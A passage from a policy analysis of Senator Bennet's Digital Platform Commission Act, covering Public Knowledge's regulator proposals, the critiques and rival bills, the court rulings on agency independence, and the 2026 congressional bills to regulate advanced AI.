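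The group linked this idea to its platform proposal on the day of Altman's testimony. In Public Knowledge's *Submission for the Hearing Record* (2023), its competition policy director, Charlotte Slaiman, quoted Clough and asked Congress for a new authority that would coordinate AI policy and lend expertise across the government. She wrote that the new authority would be "well-placed within the Digital Platform Regulator" the group already wanted. She also wrote that existing agencies should meanwhile use their current powers against fraudulent or discriminatory AI products. Slaiman cited Feld's book but did not mention Bennet's bill.

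Public Knowledge does not appear to have endorsed S. 1671 by name. Its page of resources about a digital regulator has entries as late as May 2024 and lists press releases applauding both 2022 bills, but none for the 2023 version. The group had not turned against the bill, since the same page links to a January 2024 letter in which Bennet, Welch and two other senators promoted it. But the May 2022 endorsement was for a text without the new AI provisions, so it does not amount to approval of them.

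Chris Lewis, the group's president, gave a fuller account in November 2023 at one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings that Schumer and three other senators held with outside experts. Lewis put a comprehensive privacy law first. He wanted it to let companies collect only the personal data they need, which would limit what they can use to train AI, and to give people the right to delete their data. He also wanted it to ban algorithmic discrimination and make companies audit their systems for it. He argued that the law would help competition too, because the largest companies have far more personal data than start-ups can obtain.

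When an AI system causes harm, Lewis would first check whether existing law covers it. He opposed special "AI policy" where current policy is enough, and gave copyright as an example. He would hold users responsible for malicious or negligent use, but not for faults built into a system. He would hold the developer or the company that deploys the model responsible for those, since they have access to the training data and test results. He acknowledged that dividing liability between developer and deployer would depend on the facts of each case and that Public Knowledge had no complete proposal.

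Lewis turned to the digital regulator only after that. He wanted it to have authority over AI systems as well as the platforms that use them, which is more than S. 1671 clearly provides. It would support audits, give researchers access to data, keep best practices up to date and help other agencies understand AI. It could also create "safe harbors", conditions under which an AI company would be protected from liability, though the bill has no provision for them. Safe harbors could encourage careful testing, but safe harbors with weak conditions would protect companies from the lawsuits that Lewis wanted to keep available.

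In May 2024 Public Knowledge described AI as "both a tool and a digital platform". Its *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024), a set of questions and answers, names ChatGPT as an example of a generative AI platform and proposes giving the regulator jurisdiction over platforms of every size, with lighter rules for small ones. A companion factsheet with the same title proposes that the regulator oversee "the safety of AI platforms" and advise other agencies on AI rules for their own sectors. Testing and auditing algorithms for discrimination would be mandatory.

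| Question | S. 1671 | Public Knowledge's 2024 factsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a platform? | Uncertain | Yes |
| Are small platforms covered? | No, unless the commission designates them | Yes, with lighter rules |
| Must companies audit their algorithms? | Only if the commission makes a rule | Yes |

The factsheets do not define "safety". The harms they list are racial bias, labour exploitation, disinformation and invasions of privacy and autonomy, so the group seems to have had consumer protection in mind more than tests for catastrophic risks. The factsheets do not call for licences or approval before release.

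### The 2025 paper

In April 2025 Feld and Lisa Macpherson, the group's policy director, published *Building the Digital Platform Commission*. Their announcement describes an independent commission similar to the FCC, with broad powers over competition and consumer protection. It would also conduct research and monitor whether companies complied with its remedies, and it could take them to court itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025) reported that the commission's remit would include generative AI.

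The paper drew on a workshop that Public Knowledge held in July 2024 for 25 experts, including Tom Wheeler and the Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen. They disagreed about what kind of agency would work best:

- **An independent commission.** Participants thought that commissions tend to follow their procedures closely, especially when members of the minority party are present.
- **An executive agency.** This would answer more directly to the president and might act faster, but could have trouble balancing its authority with that of other agencies.
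- **A research and standards body.** One model was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Such a body would promote transparency but have no formal enforcement powers.

A standards body would be the easiest to combine with existing AI regulators, because it would not compete with them for cases. But most participants agreed that a new regulator must be able to make and enforce rules as well as do research, and a standards body could not. They also debated whether responsibility for privacy should move to the new agency or stay with the FTC.

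Feld and Macpherson chose the commission, arguing that a new agency with its own statute would be better than stretching an old law or enlarging an existing agency. They were less sure it was politically feasible. They also acknowledged that recent Supreme Court decisions had made it harder for Congress to delegate power to agencies.

### Should one agency oversee both?

The practical case for a single agency is that the same companies often provide both platforms and AI services. One shopping app may rank products, summarise reviews with AI and offer a chatbot, all using the same customer data. A platform regulator without authority over AI could examine the ranking but not the chatbot, even if both favoured the company's own products. Public Knowledge argued in *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap*, its invitation to the paper's launch, that one agency would be more efficient than several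 trying to apply laws "written for an analog world". Bennet, Welch and colleagues similarly wrote in their January 2024 letter to Schumer that piecemeal efforts to regulate technology had failed.

A single agency could also share scarce technical staff with other agencies. Section 11 of S. 1671 would require the commission to help any federal agency that asked for its expertise. A medical device regulator could borrow the commission's engineers to examine a diagnostic model and still make the medical decision itself. This arrangement is close to what Clough proposed in 2018, and it would be useful even where the commission has no jurisdiction.

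The main difficulty is that a chatbot lacks the strong network effects of the platforms for which Feld designed his regulator. A chatbot may improve as its developer collects more data, but a user gains little directly when a stranger joins, so Feld's "cost of exclusion" would be a poor guide to the chatbot's power. Public Knowledge stretched its concept of a platform when it applied the term to ChatGPT. Data portability still makes sense for chatbots, since people may want to take their conversation history to a rival, but it does nothing to address dangerous advice from a model.

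Feld's doubts about having the FCC regulate platforms, given its long ties to telephone and cable companies, also apply to some extent to having a platform commission regulate AI. A commission that spent its first years on social networks and marketplaces could treat AI as a secondary matter, or judge it mainly by its effects on those businesses.

Adding AI to the agency's remit would also make its failure more harmful. If companies captured a combined agency, they would weaken oversight of both platforms and AI. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists how to protect such an agency from industry capture and from sharp changes between administrations among its open research questions. Public Knowledge addresses the risk in its 2024 questions and answers by saying that the new regulator should not displace the FTC, other federal agencies or the states. That is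 a sensible precaution, although it gives up some of the simplicity that the group advertised a year later.

On balance, the argument for a single agency is convincing for AI that platforms build into their services, but much weaker for developers that only supply models. Congress could bring chatbots within S. 1671 fairly easily by changing "and" to "or" in the platform definition and letting a service qualify if it has many users, even if they don't engage with each other. To cover model suppliers, Congress would have to write a separate definition, create new powers to obtain information, and decide what those companies must do before they release a model.

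## Objections, rival proposals and why the bill did not advance

The Senate sends each new bill to the committee that handles its subject, and the committee's chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Both of Bennet's bills went to the Commerce Committee and stayed there. The U.S. Congress record for S. 1671 lists no action after the referral on 18 May 2023, so the bill received no hearing or vote. Its only sponsors were Bennet and Welch, both Democrats.

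Bills that have not passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so the 2022 bills lapsed in January 2023 and S. 1671 lapsed in January 2025. Nobody seems to have reintroduced it since. In their March 2026 bibliography, Lenhart and Ramzanali list no version for the current Congress, although they list a 2026 version of the Online Privacy Act, another bill to create a new agency. Senator Michael Bennet's office still promotes the Digital Platform Commission Act on its website.

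The record contains no explanation of why the bill stalled. Most bills die in committee, usually without a public explanation, so the reasons have to be inferred from the objections to this one and from what Congress was working on instead.

### Broad powers and large fines

RealClearPolicy's *Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be Big Mistake* accepted that Congress might need stronger competition tools but argued that Bennet's 2022 bill went far beyond that. The commission could regulate almost everything platforms do and fine them up to 15 percent of global revenue. The article credited light regulation for America's lead in technology and called Europe a poor model because none of the great technology companies had come from there. In May 2023, Consumer Finance Monitor wrote that lawmakers seemed wary of stifling innovation.

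Bennet and Welch replied that the alternative was worse. In their one-page summary of the 2023 bill, they complained that lawmakers kept offering "narrow, reactive solutions after problems have arisen". They expected this to continue because the technology changes quickly and is hard to regulate.

The comparison with Europe is weak evidence. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the EU began applying its main privacy law in 2018 and adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022, so those laws cannot explain why the companies emerged in America. The proposed fines are not unusual, since the Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of global turnover, or 20 percent for repeat offences.

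The complaint about breadth is harder to answer because the bill leaves most of the rules to the commission. A company reading it in 2023 could not have known whether it would face a few reporting duties or have to redesign its main product. Supporters regard that flexibility as the main advantage of an expert agency, but it also makes it hard to win over senators who don't already trust the agency.

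### Control over speech

Conservatives were more worried about censorship. Blaze Media's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* compared the commission to the Biden administration's abandoned disinformation board and warned that the Code Council would include "disinformation" experts. It suggested that commissioners who disliked how Elon Musk ran Twitter could designate the platform as systemically important and impose whatever rules they could get away with. Harmeet Dhillon, a lawyer and former Republican National Committee member, called the bill unconstitutional.

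Part of this is mistaken. The commission would have to designate any platform that met the bill's four criteria, whoever owned it, and Blaze Media itself thought Twitter met them. Also, the president's party could hold no more than three of the five seats.

The underlying worry is still reasonable. The sponsors' findings list disinformation and hate speech among the harms that platforms cause, and the commission could require large platforms to publish risk assessments on harmful content. A platform that expected its regulator to read those assessments might remove lawful posts to avoid trouble, even if no rule required it. The First Amendment would limit any direct order to remove them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to display are protected expression. But informal pressure is much harder to challenge in court than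 a written rule.

Supporters mostly answered by citing the commission's independence. Feld had argued in 2022 that an independent commission would resist presidents of either party who tried to manipulate online debate. That argument depended on commissioners being able to refuse a president without losing their jobs.

### Overlap with the FTC

Critics could reasonably ask why Congress should create another agency when one already polices technology companies. Bennet argued that the FTC and the Justice Department lacked the expert staff and resources for sustained oversight, according to TechTarget's *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms*. His spokesperson added that antitrust reform would do nothing about biased algorithms, harmful content or products that addict young people. The bill would have the commission sign an agreement with both agencies to coordinate their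 work.

Mark MacCarthy, who supports a new regulator, gave a fuller reply in Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023), using data portability as his example. European privacy regulators adopted the safeguard Feld wanted, so a company that receives a user's contact list may not market to the people on it. That restriction may harm competition, because a small network needs to reach its new users' friends to grow. Somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for more competition, and MacCarthy thought that two separate agencies would produce incoherent policy.

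This is a good argument for giving both subjects to one agency, but that agency could be the FTC, which already handles both. MacCarthy objected that the FTC has to watch nearly every industry and supervising platforms as well would leave it unable to do both jobs well. He still called giving it the work "an enormous step in the right direction". If a new agency was not possible, he wanted Congress to pass the new rules anyway, let the FTC enforce them and perhaps move the work to a separate body years later. He noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission had begun inside the FTC.

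### Capture and resources

Marshall Van Alstyne, a professor of information systems at Boston University, told TechTarget that more oversight was a good idea in principle but that the industry could outspend nearly any government-funded body. He suggested making platforms more transparent to one another, so that competitors with the money, the talent and a motive could report misconduct.

The bill would rely on competitors to a small extent, because they could file complaints. But it would give them no new access to a platform's data, which it would share only with nonprofit researchers. Competitors also have their own reasons to accuse each other, so the commission would still need enough engineers to check their reports.

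A regulator can also fail by growing too close to the companies it oversees. The bill limits industry seats and commissioners' shareholdings, but supporters do not consider the problem solved. Feld and Kimmelman were among the experts who discussed it at a summit in February 2026. Drawing on that meeting, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* whether an industry fee or tax could replace annual appropriations. That might protect the agency from hostile budget cuts, although relying on fees from a few large companies would give it reason to please them.

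### Rival bills and a crowded agenda

Bennet's proposal also competed with other proposals to regulate the same companies. In 2022, supporters of technology regulation, including Public Knowledge, were trying to pass antitrust bills that had already cleared committee. Brookings said one of them, which would have banned large platforms from discriminating against competitors, almost became law.

The closest rival to S. 1671 was the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, S. 2597, which Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced ten weeks later, on 27 July 2023. Their commission would regulate competition, transparency, privacy and national security. Dominant platforms would need a licence to operate, and the commission could revoke it for repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that caused significant harm to consumers.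 Bennet's bill contains no measure as drastic. The Warren-Graham bill had a Republican sponsor, and the senators announced it in the *New York Times*, but Congress did not pass it either.

Bennet tried to use the interest in AI to revive his own bill. On 19 September 2023, after the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, Bennet (2023) wrote to Schumer that "this moment requires a new federal agency" and offered the Digital Platform Commission as a model. He argued that an independent regulator could turn Schumer's general principles into rules and adapt them as the technology developed. The AI roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues released in May 2024 did not propose a new regulator. It left legislation to the existing committees and called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI innovation.

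Partisanship probably explains only part of the bill's failure. Democrats controlled the Senate in both Congresses, so Republicans could not have stopped the Commerce Committee from holding a hearing. They could have blocked the bill later, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans controlled the House from January 2023. A committee chair therefore had little reason to spend time on a bill with no Republican support. But the Warren–Graham bill had a Republican sponsor and still failed, which suggests that it was hard to persuade Congress to create a new agency even with support from both parties.

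In 2024 Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee that held Bennet's bill, S. 1671, released a draft privacy law with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the corresponding House committee. According to Lenhart and Ramzanali, the draft would have created a new bureau inside the FTC. Cantwell thus chose to expand an existing agency, the easier route that MacCarthy had expected Congress to prefer. Her choice is only circumstantial evidence of why Bennet's bill did not advance, and the draft came almost a year after the bill.

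### Less deference to agencies after *Loper Bright*

The Supreme Court has since changed how much a new commission could do. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

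Whether the bill covers chatbots depends on how one reads the "and" in its definition of a platform. Before *Loper Bright*, a court would have had to accept the looser reading if the commission chose it, the text was unclear and the reading was reasonable, but now the court would choose the reading itself.

The commission would keep more freedom where Congress had clearly given it a decision to make. Section 10, for example, requires it to define which platforms have significant nationwide effects. A judge would check that the definition stayed within the statute and that the commission had explained it properly, but would not replace it with another.

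Lenhart and Ramzanali also point to *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic and political importance. If the commission used its general rulemaking power to make Amazon separate its marketplace from its own retail business, Amazon would cite that case, because the bill never mentions structural separation.

### Independence after *Slaughter*

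In March 2025 President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC whose term ran until September 2029. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Trump said he removed her because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

Public Knowledge (2025) filed a brief supporting her. It argued that the Constitution lets Congress structure agencies and gives the president no general power to fire their members. It also relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being fired at will, and warned that Congress had built dozens of agencies on the same model.

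The brief also described the FTC's actions since the removals and concluded that it had "de facto ceased to be an independent agency". The FTC had approved an advertising merger with conditions about boycotts of media outlets, which Public Knowledge considered unrelated to antitrust law. It had also demanded documents from Media Matters, a watchdog group that had reported on advertisements appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand, finding that the FTC had acted in retaliation.

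The Court ruled against Slaughter in June 2026. According to The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026), a six-justice majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the president must be able to remove any officer who exercises executive power. The article describes presidents' ability to oversee independent agencies' regulations as they do other agencies' as a welcome result, but calls the ruling's wider consequences mixed and potentially troubling.

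Feld's 2022 argument about independence no longer holds after this ruling. S. 1671, like the FCC's statute, never had a clause protecting commissioners from removal, although Public Knowledge listed the FCC among the agencies with such protection. The independence of Bennet's commissioners would have depended on custom and on courts inferring a protection that Congress had not written. Adding a clause now would not help, because a body that writes binding rules, investigates companies and penalises them almost certainly exercises executive power.

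The limit on party membership would do little to replace protection from removal. A president could dismiss the two commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three would still be a quorum. Experts at Public Knowledge's 2024 workshop expected minority members to bring procedural discipline, but that would last only while the president let those members stay.

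The FTC's experience is a hard test of Feld's claim, because the FTC had the written protection that Bennet's commission would have lacked. In the Media Matters case, the agency applied political pressure and a court resisted it. Courts could also review the new commission's decisions, and state attorneys general could enforce its rules if the commission stopped doing so. Those safeguards are useful, but they work slowly and mostly after the damage is done.

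The ruling also strengthens the conservative objection, because a president of either party could replace commissioners who refused to pressure an unfriendly platform. Supporters of a platform commission now have more reason to write limits on its power over content into the statute rather than rely on its commissioners.

### The AI bills of 2026

Support for a new agency outlasted Bennet's bill. At a Washington conference in February 2026, Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, said the government was "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and needed another agency. Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) reported that his fellow panellists, including Public Knowledge's Chris Lewis, also favoured a specialised agency over the FCC or FTC. Lewis said the states had stepped in because the federal government had not.

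By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate advanced AI, and all three would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised a bill that she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised one leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.
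- **The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft comes from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow.

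| | S. 1671 | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Five-member commission | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Main target | Digital platforms | Advanced AI | Advanced AI | Advanced AI |
| Who checks the systems | Outside auditors, if the commission makes a rule | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |
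| Can the government block a dangerous model? | No express power | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes |

These bills would reach developers that only supply models to other businesses, the companies S. 1671 handles worst, if their models were advanced enough. The bills are not designed to make a social network share data with a rival or to stop a marketplace from favouring its own products, so passing any of them would not create a platform regulator. MONITOR also goes further than Public Knowledge's 2024 factsheets, which did not call for approval before release.

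A regulator inside the Commerce Department would lack formal independence, because the Commerce Secretary answers to the president. Before *Slaughter*, that would have made it very different from Bennet's commission. Now the president could dismiss the head of either body, and the main remaining difference is that a commission has several members who deliberate and vote. Using an existing department also saves the sponsors some of the work of building a separate agency, but not all the delay. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, apart from emergency powers to halt dangerous models.

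The bills' immediate prospects are poor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bills in the next one, which Democrats will control.

Bennet could reintroduce his own bill then too. He ran for governor of Colorado in 2026 but lost the Democratic primary on 30 June (Paul, 2026, *Phil Weiser overcomes big spending, name ID to beat Michael Bennet*). The winner, state attorney general Phil Weiser, had praised the Digital Platform Commission Act when Bennet first introduced it. Bennet remains in the Senate, and his term runs until January 2029.
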